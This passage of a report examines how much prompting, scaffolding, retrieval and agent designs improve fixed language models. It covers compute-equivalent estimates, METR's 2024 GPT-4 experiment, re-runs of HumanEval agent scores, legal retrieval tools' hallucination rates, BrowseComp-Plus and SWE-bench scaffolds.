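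They plotted the combined total against the dates of the enhancements and found a trend of about one order of magnitude a year. The trend was 0.6 orders of magnitude a year with M at 0.3, and 1.6 with M at 0.8.

### How much of the trend is tooling

Lifland and colleagues did not separate tooling from training, but their formula can be used to do so roughly. This report's calculation below applies it to the final totals in their table, which run to October 2023. The calculation is done first with all five types, then without data enhancements, because those change a model's weights. The last two columns show each type's contribution in orders of magnitude.

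| Type | Final total | Orders of magnitude | Contribution, all types | Contribution, without data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 169 | 2.23 | 2.23 | |
| Solution choice | 161 | 2.21 | 1.32 | 2.21 |
| Prompting | 45 | 1.65 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Scaffolding | 44 | 1.64 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Tools | 16 | 1.20 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Combined | | | 4.7 | 4.0 |

All five types combined come to about 4.7 orders of magnitude, or 45,000 times more compute. Without data enhancements, the largest type, the total is about 4 orders of magnitude, or 11,000 times. The total falls so little because every other type moves up a place in the formula and counts for more. The small difference therefore does not show that training mattered little.

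Even the lower total includes training as well as tooling, since all three entries under tools involved both. Leaving them out brings the total to 3.8. The data total jumps from 30 to 134 at an entry whose composability is 0, which should have left it unchanged, and the write-up does not explain the jump. Carrying 30 forward would reduce the combined total for all five types from 4.7 to 4.3.

Excluding the data enhancements also lowers the trend, from a little over 0.9 orders of magnitude a year to just under 0.8. Without them, the series rises from 1.4 orders of magnitude in May 2020, when it starts with few-shot prompting, to 4 about three and a half years later.

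Part of this growth came from spending more on each answer. Davidson and colleagues had estimated that LATS multiplied the cost per answer on HumanEval by 80. Lifland and colleagues checked with the LATS developers, who confirmed a figure of about 168, well over the limit of 100 that Lifland's team had set. Lifland's team acknowledged that rising costs biased their trend upwards, but thought the enhancements they had missed would roughly cancel this out.

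They also collected scores that weaken the lower bound of 10 for LATS on HumanEval. The bound holds only if GPT-3.5 with LATS beats plain GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues reported 83.8% for GPT-3.5 with LATS and 80.1% for plain GPT-4, but four papers' scores for plain GPT-4 ranged from 67% to 87%, and the highest of these is above the LATS score.

### What the trend predicts for GPT-4

At one order of magnitude a year, GPT-4 with the best enhancements of December 2026, about 3.7 years after its release, should match a model trained with about 5,000 times more compute that has only the enhancements of early 2023. Lifland and colleagues did not extend their line that far. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4's training, so the equivalent training run would take about 10²⁹ operations. The largest known run listed by Epoch AI, for xAI's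 Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

| Orders of magnitude a year | Equivalent increase over GPT-4's training compute | Compared with Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (M = 0.3) | about 170 times | 7 times |
| 0.8 (no data enhancements) | about 900 times | 40 times |
| 1.0 (M = 0.6) | about 5,000 times | 200 times |
| 1.6 (M = 0.8) | about 800,000 times | 35,000 times |

These figures imply that, on the central trend, better enhancements alone should by now have produced almost as large an improvement in GPT-4 as the increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 did. That increase was about four orders of magnitude, as the same source puts GPT-2's training at 1.9 × 10²¹ operations. The figures do not mean that GPT-4 should now beat Grok 4, because the hypothetical larger model uses the training methods of early 2023, and developers have since learned to get more out of the same compute.

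Fixed models probably can't improve that much. Lifland and colleagues thought it practically impossible for enhancements to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would cap GPT-2's gain on that task below four orders of magnitude. Yet their formula already gives a larger gain for the enhancements available in 2023. The formula's numbers may not apply to GPT-2, because many enhancements work only on larger models, but a method that implies such a large gain probably overestimates it by multiplying the separate gains together. Davidson and colleagues likewise suspected that the combined CEG of several enhancements would be much lower than the product of their separate CEGs, and did not know whether there was a ceiling.

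Lifland and colleagues expected diminishing returns on any one model, which would bend the line downwards. This would be hard to see in their data, because researchers keep moving to larger models and looking for enhancements that suit them.

Other forecasters adopted the general idea, often without separating tooling from training. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) stated that enhancements after pre-training could significantly improve capabilities at low cost, citing both fine-tuning and access to software tools as examples. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that better training methods and larger training runs together equalled more than a tenfold increase in compute each year, and that post-training enhancements raised this to more than thirtyfold. That implies the enhancements contributed a factor of about 3 a year.

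Lifland later became more cautious. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (May 2025), he listed the tenfold trend among his evidence but said to take it "very lightly". His best guess for all software progress, including better training methods, was 6.3 times a year, lower than the 2024 trend's figure for enhancements alone.

In their 2024 write-up, he and his colleagues had already recommended that future work mostly drop CEG and track raw scores, especially over long periods. They proposed running one fixed base model on a set of benchmarks with different combinations of enhancements. Much of the code was freely available, and they were surprised to find so little published research on how the enhancements combine.

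## 2024: the first controlled tests and the dispute over coding scores

In March 2024, the same month as that proposal, METR published roughly the kind of experiment that Lifland and colleagues wanted, and found at most a modest gain from tooling. That month, the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that agents might bring more progress in 2024 than the next generation of models. He relied on coding scores that held up badly when other researchers repeated the tests.

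### METR's experiment on GPT-4

METR wanted to know how large a safety margin evaluators should leave when they test a model for dangerous abilities. A developer might improve the software around a model soon after the test, or a thief might steal the weights and do the same. If large improvements were easy, a reassuring test result would soon be out of date.

The experiment used 195 tasks in 12 families. Question answering made up 61% of the weight and included questions from GAIA and the difficult GPQA benchmark, along with rough numerical estimates made without internet access. Coding and computer work accounted for another 36%, with tasks such as repairing a faulty server, copying a simple web game and solving programming puzzles. The rest was two easy hacking exercises and one machine-learning experiment.

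METR built four scaffolds, each adding to the one before:

1. The basic scaffold had a short prompt and let the model run Python code and type commands.
2. The second used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool requests.
3. The third added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing the web and viewing images, along with a revised prompt.
4. The fourth had the model propose eight actions at each step, and a reward model picked one. METR made the reward model by fine-tuning a copy of the same GPT model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

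The model proposing the actions stayed fixed throughout, though the fourth scaffold needed some training for the model that judged them.

After post-training had added 25 points, METR's three additions together raised the score by a further 8, from 30% to 38%. Each score has a 95% range of 6 points either way. If the two scores are treated as independent, the range for the gain is roughly zero to 16 points, although a task-by-task comparison might narrow it. The additions may therefore have had no effect, but they are unlikely to have helped as much as post-training did.

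AutoGPT and a version of ReAct from the LangChain toolkit were the two public scaffolds that did worse than the basic one. ReAct did very poorly until METR gave it the basic scaffold's code for shortening long outputs and stopping commands that ran too long. METR concluded that small differences in prompts or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse by accident. It could not include Reflexion or LATS because they are designed for tasks where an agent can submit several answers and get feedback on each, which METR's tasks did not allow.

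METR gave two reasons why its estimates might be too high. First, the way it chose tasks tends to exaggerate differences between agents. It picked tasks that it expected to separate these agents, and it kept some task families only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in them. Second, it spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so that model's score of 5% may be too low, which would make OpenAI's post-training look more valuable than it was.

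The test might also have understated the possible gains. OpenAI might already have optimised GPT-4 for tasks like these, leaving more room for improvement on the dangerous tasks that METR cared about. METR could fine-tune models only through OpenAI's public service, and it had not tried some obvious techniques, such as training GPT-4 on human demonstrations. It had also designed its tools mainly for GPT-4, which may have lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score. That would have widened the gap between the two models and made the 8-point gain look too small by comparison.

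Training on demonstrations would not have counted as tooling in any case. METR tentatively concluded that dramatically improving a model was not easy once the developer had competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent, but it still expected substantial room for improvement.

### Ng's forecast and the 95.1%

On 20 March, Ng wrote in The Batch (2024), a weekly newsletter, that he expected agents to drive massive progress that year, "perhaps even more than the next generation of foundation models". He compared the usual way of using a language model to asking someone to write an essay from start to finish without pressing backspace. An agent could outline the essay, search for facts, write a draft, look for weak arguments and revise. According to *What's next for AI agentic workflows featuring Andrew Ng of AI Fund*, a summary of a talk he gave around the same time, good agent designs could bring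 existing models to the level people might see in GPT-5.

Ng's evidence came from HumanEval, the benchmark on which Reflexion scored 91%. GPT-3.5 alone solved 48.1% of the problems and GPT-4 alone solved 67.0%, but GPT-3.5 in an agent loop solved up to 95.1%. Ng wrote that the gain from the loop dwarfed the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

He did not name the source of the 95.1%, but it matches a result that Zhong, Wang and Shang (2024) reported in *Debug like a Human* for LDB, a scaffold for fixing bugs. When a program fails an example test, LDB runs it on that test again and records the values of the variables after each short block of code. The model checks whether each block does what the task requires, then rewrites the program. This repeats up to ten times. In one task, the program had to reject any list that contained the same number more than twice, but GPT-3.5's program rejected any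 list with a repeated number. Using LDB's record of the run, GPT-3.5 found the faulty line and corrected it.

GPT-4 wrote most of the correct answers behind LDB's 95.1% score, so GPT-3.5 did not get from 48.1% to 95.1% this way. Zhong and colleagues started GPT-3.5 on programs that Reflexion had already produced, 91.5% of which were correct, and it repaired some of the rest. They had said that GPT-3.5 wrote those programs, but Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Agents That Matter* that GPT-4 had written them, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledged the mistake.

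LDB raised the score by much less when GPT-3.5 both wrote and debugged the programs. The table compares Ng's figures with those of Zhong and colleagues and with a later re-run by Kapoor and colleagues.

| Source | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-4 alone | GPT-3.5 in a loop | Gain from GPT-4 | Gain from the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Batch | 48.1% | 67.0% | 95.1% | 18.9 points | 47.0 points |
| Zhong and colleagues | 73.8% | 87.2% | 82.9% | 13.4 points | 9.1 points |
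| Kapoor and colleagues | 73.9% | 89.6% | 80.2% | 15.7 points | 6.3 points |

The loop added two and a half times as much as the new model in Ng's figures, but less than the new model in the other figures.

The scores for the plain models also vary widely. OpenAI had released several versions of each, and researchers may have prompted them differently. Anyone who compares an early score for a plain model with a later score for an agent credits the agent with any gains from OpenAI's updates.

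Reflexion's score with GPT-4 has the same weakness. Lifland and colleagues' four figures for plain GPT-4 were 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%, so Reflexion's gain could be anywhere from 4 to 24 points. Shinn and colleagues, who developed Reflexion, gave the baseline as 80.1% in one place and 82% in another. A 24-point gain would be about as large as the one METR measured from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, while a 4-point gain would mean solving six or seven more problems.

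### Simple retries against complex agents

Developers of these agents had mostly not checked whether much simpler software would do as well. Kapoor and colleagues tried three strategies:

- Retry calls the same model up to five times and stops when a program passes the example tests in the problem description.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5, so that later attempts differ more from the first.
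- Escalation starts with a small, cheap model, Llama-3 8B. Each time a program fails the example tests, it moves to a more expensive model, ending with GPT-4.

They ran these strategies and three published agents five times each on HumanEval's 164 problems, using the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and recorded the cost. They then repeated the test with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, because HumanEval's answers were more likely to be in the training data of newer models.

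| | Score, April 2024 model | Cost of all 164 problems | Score, June 2023 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 | 86.5% |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 | 88.8% |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 | 90.6% |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 | 87.6% |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 | 80.2% |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 | 83.5% |
| LDB, with GPT-4 throughout | 93.3% | $6.36 | 91.2% |

Reflexion and LATS did worse than GPT-4 alone with both versions of the model, and LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming. LDB matched warming but cost more than twice as much. A weaker model in an elaborate scaffold could also cost more than a better model alone. LATS with GPT-3.5 solved 80.4% of the problems for $9.49, while GPT-4 alone solved 89.6% for $1.93.

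Kapoor and colleagues argued that researchers should always report cost with accuracy, even if they care only about good designs, because anyone can raise accuracy by calling a model repeatedly. METR (2026) later specified more precisely that a raw score is enough if, given a reasonable budget, extra spending barely changes it. If extra spending keeps raising the score, the measure has to account for that. A raw score was enough for METR's 2024 experiment, because its agents had stopped improving by the time they reached their token limit.

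### What the example tests contribute

HumanEval problem descriptions usually include a few example tests, while hidden tests decide the score. Retrying works because an agent can run its program on the examples and stop when it passes. A plain model can read the examples but cannot run its program on them, so some of the agent's advantage comes from having a verifier, whatever its method of planning or reflection.

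A program can pass the examples and still fail the hidden tests. Escalation lost accuracy because it accepted some such programs from the cheaper models instead of sending those problems to GPT-4.

Reflexion relies on tests that the model writes, up to six per problem, and many of these are wrong. Of the HumanEval programs that failed such tests, 40% were correct, so GPT-4 was being made to repair working code. About 1% of the HumanEval programs that passed were wrong, compared with 16% on MBPP, another set of Python problems, where Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%. Bad tests may also be why Reflexion did worse than plain GPT-4 in the re-run. Warming used the examples supplied with each problem instead, so if bad tests were the cause, its higher score is weaker evidence against reflection than it looks.

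Differences in scoring added to the confusion. Three HumanEval problems have no example tests. Reflexion and LATS left these out, LATS also dropped a fourth, and LDB added the missing tests. Omitting three or four problems can change a score by only about 2 points. LATS made a larger error by checking some programs against only part of the hidden tests, which added about 3 points to its score. Kapoor and colleagues measured 88.0% for LATS with GPT-4, against a published 94.4%.

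On other benchmarks, developers had built knowledge of the tasks into the scaffold. WebArena tests agents on 812 tasks, mostly in copies of real websites. STeP, the top-ranked agent, scored 35.8%, more than double the score of the best agent in the original WebArena paper. Its developers had written instructions for particular kinds of task in the benchmark. For example, STeP opened user profiles on the copy of Reddit by adding the username to the web address in a fixed format, a method that would fail if the site changed its addresses. This design was sensible for the developers' goal of automating tasks known in advance, but the score is poor evidence of how STeP would do on an unfamiliar website. Kapoor and colleagues examined 17 agent benchmarks and found that seven had no held-out tasks and no stated plans to add any.

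### The case for iteration

Ng's supporters can reply that retrying is a gain from tooling. Warming does not change GPT-4's weights, yet it raised the score by about 4 points with both versions of the model and removed roughly a third of the failures. The re-run is evidence against elaborate designs, but it supports simply giving a model more than one try.

That is a fair point, but Ng had claimed more. His essay writer improves a draft by finding its faults, whereas warming discards a failed program and starts again. A gain of 4 points is also far below the 47 points he cited.

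Zhong and colleagues have better evidence that revision helps. With GPT-3.5, repeated sampling stopped helping after two or three rounds, while LDB kept improving through all ten rounds and reached 84.1% after twenty. They attributed the difference to the new information from each run of the program. Kapoor and colleagues did not try warming with GPT-3.5, so their results do not contradict this. Shinn and colleagues' gain from reflection on harder problems also supports revision, but it was only four problems out of 50.

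The model has to be good enough to use the feedback. LDB added 9.1 points to GPT-3.5's score but only 0.6 to the score of StarCoder, a much weaker model. Reflexion added nothing to the score of a StarCoder version fine-tuned for chat. GPT-4 could use the feedback but needed it less often, which may be why LDB did no better than warming on that model.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that tooling helped more on a different task, retrieving all the Wikipedia articles needed to answer a HotpotQA question. DSPy, a toolkit that searches for effective prompts, raised the success rate of a fixed Llama-3 70B from 44.8% to 62.2% by adding worked examples and formatting instructions. The instructions alone raised it to 52.7%, so the examples added 9.5 points. With GPT-3.5, the same instructions lowered the score from 43.6% to 37.7%. The full prompt more than tripled Llama's running cost, although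 a search for cheaper prompts cut that cost by 41% with similar accuracy.

Ng's later account of reflection was more modest than his forecast. In *Agentic Design Patterns Part 2, Reflection*, he wrote that he was delighted by how much it had improved his applications "in a few cases".

HumanEval was poorly suited to showing a large gain, because plain GPT-4 already scored near 90% and even a perfect agent could add only about 10 points. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether planning, reflection and debugging would help more on harder programming tasks, such as the real software problems in SWE-bench.

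## 2023 to 2026: what retrieval added

Unlike HumanEval problems, which are self-contained, many tasks depend on facts that the model never learned or that changed after its training. Retrieval can supply those facts without retraining. By 2023, companies were also promising that retrieval would stop models from inventing answers.

### How retrieval works

The usual method, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, has five steps:

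1. Software splits the documents into passages, often of a few hundred words.
2. A separate model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The same model turns the question into a vector, q. Software compares it with each passage's vector, p, usually by cosine similarity, (q·p)/(|q||p|), which is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction.
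4. Software puts the question and the nearest passages, often five or ten of them, in the prompt.
5. The language model writes an answer, often with citations.

An older alternative, keyword search, ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Its standard form is called BM25.

Retrieval helps most when a model's knowledge is missing or outdated. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked when a court decided a case. If the case is obscure, the model may produce a plausible but wrong year. With the court's record in the prompt, it only has to copy the date. But retrieval can't make a model reason well about the retrieved text, and passages that look relevant but aren't can make its answers worse.

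### Early estimates and promises

Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey measured each gain as the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount, and it reported large gains for two retrieval systems. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to use a web browser, had a gain equivalent to more than 13 times the training compute on questions that need long answers. RETRO, a DeepMind system that looks up similar text while predicting the next word, had a gain equivalent to 43 times the training compute on a set of Wikipedia articles.

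Both systems involved further training, so neither figure measures tooling on a fixed model. The WebGPT figure measures the value of extra fine-tuning data, not the value of adding a browser. Davidson and colleagues based it on the finding that eight times as many human demonstrations of browsing improved WebGPT more than a 13-fold increase in model size did. Their other estimate, above 220 on a test of truthfulness, does compare WebGPT with plain GPT-3, but WebGPT also generated several answers and submitted the best.

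RETRO's gain was between 8 and 17 on a collection of web pages and close to nothing on two other tests. Lifland and colleagues cut the gain to about 2 for an average task, because the Wikipedia articles closely resembled text RETRO could look up. They also thought RETRO largely duplicated WebGPT, so adding it raised their running total for tools from 8 to only 9.

Companies that sold research tools to lawyers promised much more. In 2023, Casetext said its assistant "does not make up facts", and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In February 2024, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". A month later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said hallucination was solvable if AI did research before answering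 (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, 2024). By November he thought a solution was still several years away (Rusanov, *NVIDIA CEO tells when AI will stop «hallucinating»*, 2024).

### The test of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested three of these legal tools between March and May 2024. They registered their 202 questions in advance, so they could not choose questions after seeing the answers. Eighty were general research questions, 70 had answers that depended on place or date, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers marked the answers by hand, counting an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or gave no source for its main claims.

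| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% |

Among complete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinated, compared with more than two fifths for each of the other tools. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave them more chances for error.

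GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. But among the questions each system answered, the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4. The Westlaw tool appears to use GPT-4, so comparing the two is the study's closest test of retrieval on a fixed model. The comparison is loose because the tool's exact model and prompts are not public.

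Many of the errors came after a successful search. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a real case, but did not mention that the court in that case had struck the law down. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court held. These errors may be harder to catch than an invented case, because a lawyer has to read the source to find them.

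Thomson Reuters complained that the first version of the study tested its Practical Law tool on a kind of research it was not meant for (LawNext, *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*, 2024). The complaint was reasonable, but when the company gave the researchers access to its Westlaw tool, that tool hallucinated about twice as often as the Practical Law one. LexisNexis told Legal Dive that its own data suggested a much lower rate, and that its promise of "hallucination-free" citations meant users could follow a link to check each one. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), the products tested appear to be older versions. The rates are therefore a poor guide to the tools of 2026, but they contradict what the companies promised in 2023 and 2024.

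### Retrieval against long inputs

Retrieval was partly a way around short context windows. GPT-3.5 Turbo could take in 16,000 tokens and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro up to a million, so users could often give Gemini whole documents.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), from Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan, compared retrieval with giving the model the whole text. Each model answered the same questions both ways, with retrieval supplying the five 300-word passages most similar to the question. On seven sets of questions, average scores were higher with the whole text than with retrieval, by 3.6 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 7.6 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 13.1 for GPT-4o. Retrieval did better only for GPT-3.5 Turbo on two further sets, whose texts averaged 147,000 words and far exceeded its context window.

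Earlier results had favoured retrieval. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which Llama 2 did as well with retrieval and a 4,000-token window as with the full document and a 16,000-token window. When researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-4, the model did better with full documents on several benchmarks. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) reports the same pattern on a later benchmark, LaRA, where weaker models relied more on retrieval and stronger ones did better with long inputs. Developers had trained models to do part of what retrieval had done for them.

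Retrieval still used far fewer tokens than supplying the full text. In the Google DeepMind comparison, the two approaches gave identical answers to 63% of questions, so the researchers tried retrieval first and supplied the full text only when the model classified the retrieved passages as insufficient. This scored within 0.2 points of the full-text approach with GPT-4o while using 61% of the tokens, and 2.2 points lower with Gemini 1.5 Pro while using 39%.

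Retrieval has particular trouble with questions that need several facts. To find the nationality of a song's performer, a system must first identify the performer, so a single search based on the original question may miss the nationality. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues measured this problem in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), using news questions that each need two to four facts. The ten passages closest to each question contained at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but every needed fact for only 19%.

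GPT-5 answered 60% of 50 questions correctly with those ten passages, and 86% when given every article it needed plus 20 irrelevant ones. This comparison favors long inputs, because retrieval had to search all 609 articles. In a fairer test on scientific papers, both methods drew on the same 11 papers for each question. All five leading models still scored higher with full papers, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test had only 38 answerable questions, but three openly available models showed the same pattern on a larger set.

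### BrowseComp: better search or a better model

An agent can search repeatedly, using each result to choose the next query. OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) tests this with 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. On the open web, a higher score could come from a better model, a better search engine or a newly published page.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the model from that of the search tool by using a fixed set of documents. To build the set, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model the questions with their answers and had it look for supporting web pages. People then spent more than 400 hours checking every clue. This left 830 questions and about 100,000 documents, most of them misleading pages on related subjects. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. The results cover all four cells of a two-by-two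 comparison.

| | Keyword search | Vector search | Gain from vector search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 points |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 points |
| Gain from GPT-5 | 41.3 points | 34.7 points | |

Switching to vector search more than doubled GPT-4.1's score with no change to the model's weights, but replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 added about twice as many points. Together, the two changes raised the score from 14.6% to 70.1%. Vector search accounts for 26% to 38% of that rise, depending on which change is counted first.

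The table compares two search tools, so it understates what search adds to a model without it. The much weaker Qwen3-32B found only 3% of the evidence with keyword search and answered 3.5% of the questions. Most of GPT-4.1's 35% score therefore probably depended on search.

GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of questions correctly when Chen and colleagues put all the supporting documents in its prompt. Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% correctly in the same test, up from 10.4% with vector search. These scores suggest a large capability overhang, since both models could answer far more questions than they did with an ordinary search tool. But software alone may not be able to close the gap, because the researchers already knew the answers when they gathered the documents.

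GPT-5's main advantage was its searching. It made about 22 searches per question with the vector tool, against 9 for GPT-4.1 and fewer than one for Qwen3-32B, even though the prompt told every model to search. Some of this advantage reflects extra computing rather than different weights. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20B model from low to high increased its score from 13.4% to 34.6% and its searches from about 2 to 24 per question. But at high effort it still scored half as much as GPT-5 while making slightly more searches. GPT-5 found 79% of the evidence and gpt-oss-20B found 49%, so the number of searches explains only part of the difference. The rest probably came from training, which would include learning to make better choices about what to search for.

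Training a model to search did not guarantee a better result. Search-R1, a Qwen model fine-tuned for search, scored 10.4%, the same as Qwen3-32B, and made fewer than two searches per question.

A tool for reading whole documents raised GPT-4.1's score by another 8 points, to 43.6%. It added just over 1 point for Qwen3-32B, which rarely used it. Vector search added 7 points for Qwen3-32B, less than it added for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. A model has to be good enough to use a search tool, but a very good model can partly make up for a poor tool by searching again.

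### Search agents in 2026

Later work suggests that the keyword search in this comparison was a weak baseline. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) reports that tuning keyword search for long documents raised a gpt-oss-20B agent's accuracy by 71% in relative terms. Vector search had given the same model a 64% gain in Chen and colleagues' high-effort runs. If the two set-ups are comparable, much of vector search's apparent advantage came from poorly tuned keyword search.

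*SAGE* (2026) found that keyword search consistently beat vector search on its own set of research tasks. It suggests that BrowseComp-Plus favoured vector search because its vector index covered only the first 4,096 tokens of each document. Answers often appear near the start, so leaving out the rest removes distractions. These results still support the claim that retrieval improves a fixed model's performance, but they weaken the case that the gains come from more sophisticated retrieval.

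Some designs from 2026 use simpler search tools and leave more of the work to the model. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) tests whether keyword search is enough for a capable model that can choose which results and documents to read. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), the agent has no search index and looks through the files with ordinary terminal commands. *CORE* (November 2026) instead adds structure through a coarse-to-fine search and software that manages what stays in the context window.

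*CORE* also includes a harder test of search. It uses BrowseComp-Plus questions that other researchers had matched to ClimbMix, a collection of 400 billion tokens of web text that was not assembled for those questions. Only 57 questions passed checks that ClimbMix contained evidence for every step of the answer. Some of the others may have failed because the checks were strict, but where ClimbMix lacks the evidence, no tool searching it can find the answer there.

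## 2023 to 2026: how coding agents improved on SWE-bench

To fix a bug in a large program, an agent has to find the faulty lines, which may be only a few among hundreds of thousands, and change them without breaking the rest. On SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for this work, scores rose from about 2% in 2023 to more than 80% in 2026. Developers changed both the models and the scaffolds during that period.

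### What SWE-bench asks

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a programmer has already resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the repair, and must produce a patch (a set of edits). The projects average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, and the programmers' repairs changed an average of 33 lines.

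A patch counts as working only if it passes every hidden test. Some of these tests failed before the programmer's repair and passed after it, so they check that the patch fixes the problem. Others passed both before and after, so they check that the patch doesn't break something else.

Some of the tasks were unfair. In one, the hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that programmers had agreed on in a discussion not shown to the model. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a review of 1,699 tasks by 93 software developers, with three checking each task. OpenAI rejected 68% of these and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

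GPT-4o in a scaffold called Agentless solved 16% of the original SWE-bench but 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The model and scaffold were the same in both cases, so results from the two sets do not form a single trend. A third set, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 self-contained bug fixes and is also easier than the original.

### The scores

Guo and colleagues compiled this table's results from October 2024 onwards. Those up to November 2025 are dated by the month the model came out.

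| Date | Model | Scaffold | Task set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | none, only retrieved files | original | 2.0% |
| March 2024 | not named | Devin | 570 tasks from the original | 13.9% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-agent | original | 12.5% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Agentless | Verified | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tools | Verified | 49.0% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tools | Verified | 63.2% |
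| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Tools | Verified | 73.2% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's own | Verified | 80.9% |
| By June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | Verified | 82.6% |

"Tools" is a loop with a command line and a file editor. Guo and colleagues call it "SWE-agent + tools", but *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the same scores under "Tools" and has separate scores for SWE-agent.

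For the 2023 baseline, Jimenez and colleagues ran a keyword search and put the files it found into a single prompt. In almost half of the tasks, the search found none of the files that needed changing within a 27,000-token limit. Supplying the right files raised Claude 2's score only to 4.8%, so poor retrieval was not the main problem. The model also could not run the code to check its patch.

Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, could run tests and correct its own errors. In one task described in Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin copied a faulty line from the issue into the program, ran the tests, saw the errors and corrected the line. Devin solved 79 of 570 tasks. Cognition did not name the underlying model, so outsiders could not tell how much of the gain over Claude 2 came from tooling.

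### What SWE-agent's interface changed

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) kept the model fixed and redesigned the commands it could use. They had noticed that models used an ordinary command line badly. To change several lines, a model had to rewrite the whole file or use an awkward text-replacement command, and neither showed it the result. Searches could return pages of irrelevant matches.

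SWE-agent shows the model up to 100 numbered lines of a file at a time. The model can replace a range of lines and see the result with a single command, and a syntax checker rejects edits that would introduce certain errors. Searches return at most 50 results, and if there are more, a message prompts the model to narrow its query. To save space in the context window, SWE-agent shortens all but the last five outputs to one line each.

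On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% of tasks with retrieved files alone, 11.0% with an ordinary command line and 18.0% with SWE-agent. The command line is the fairer baseline, and SWE-agent's interface improved on it by 7 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also reported a 10.7-point gain, but that compares SWE-agent, which had a worked example in its prompt, with a command-line agent that had none. When neither agent had an example, the difference was 9 points.

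They then changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent | Score on Lite |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Editor without the syntax checker | 15.0% |
| Full history of outputs | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
| No special editor | 10.3% |

With 300 tasks, the standard error of each score is about 2 points, so the drops of 2 or 3 points could be chance, though the larger drops are less likely to be. Showing search results one at a time lowered the score more than having no search commands, because GPT-4 Turbo tended to go through every match until it ran out of budget or context.

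Other developers soon built scaffolds that scored higher. OpenAI noted in August 2024 that GPT-4's score on Lite ranged from 2.7% with retrieved files to 28.3% in a scaffold called CodeR. CodeR's score was 17 points above the command-line agent's, a gain about twice what METR had measured from all its tooling on a different set of tasks. The GPT-4 versions may differ, and the tasks were public, so developers could adapt their scaffolds to them, but this is still much better evidence for the forecasters than the HumanEval results.

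### Why Agentless could beat freer agents

In SWE-agent, the model chooses each action. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, fixed the order of work in advance:

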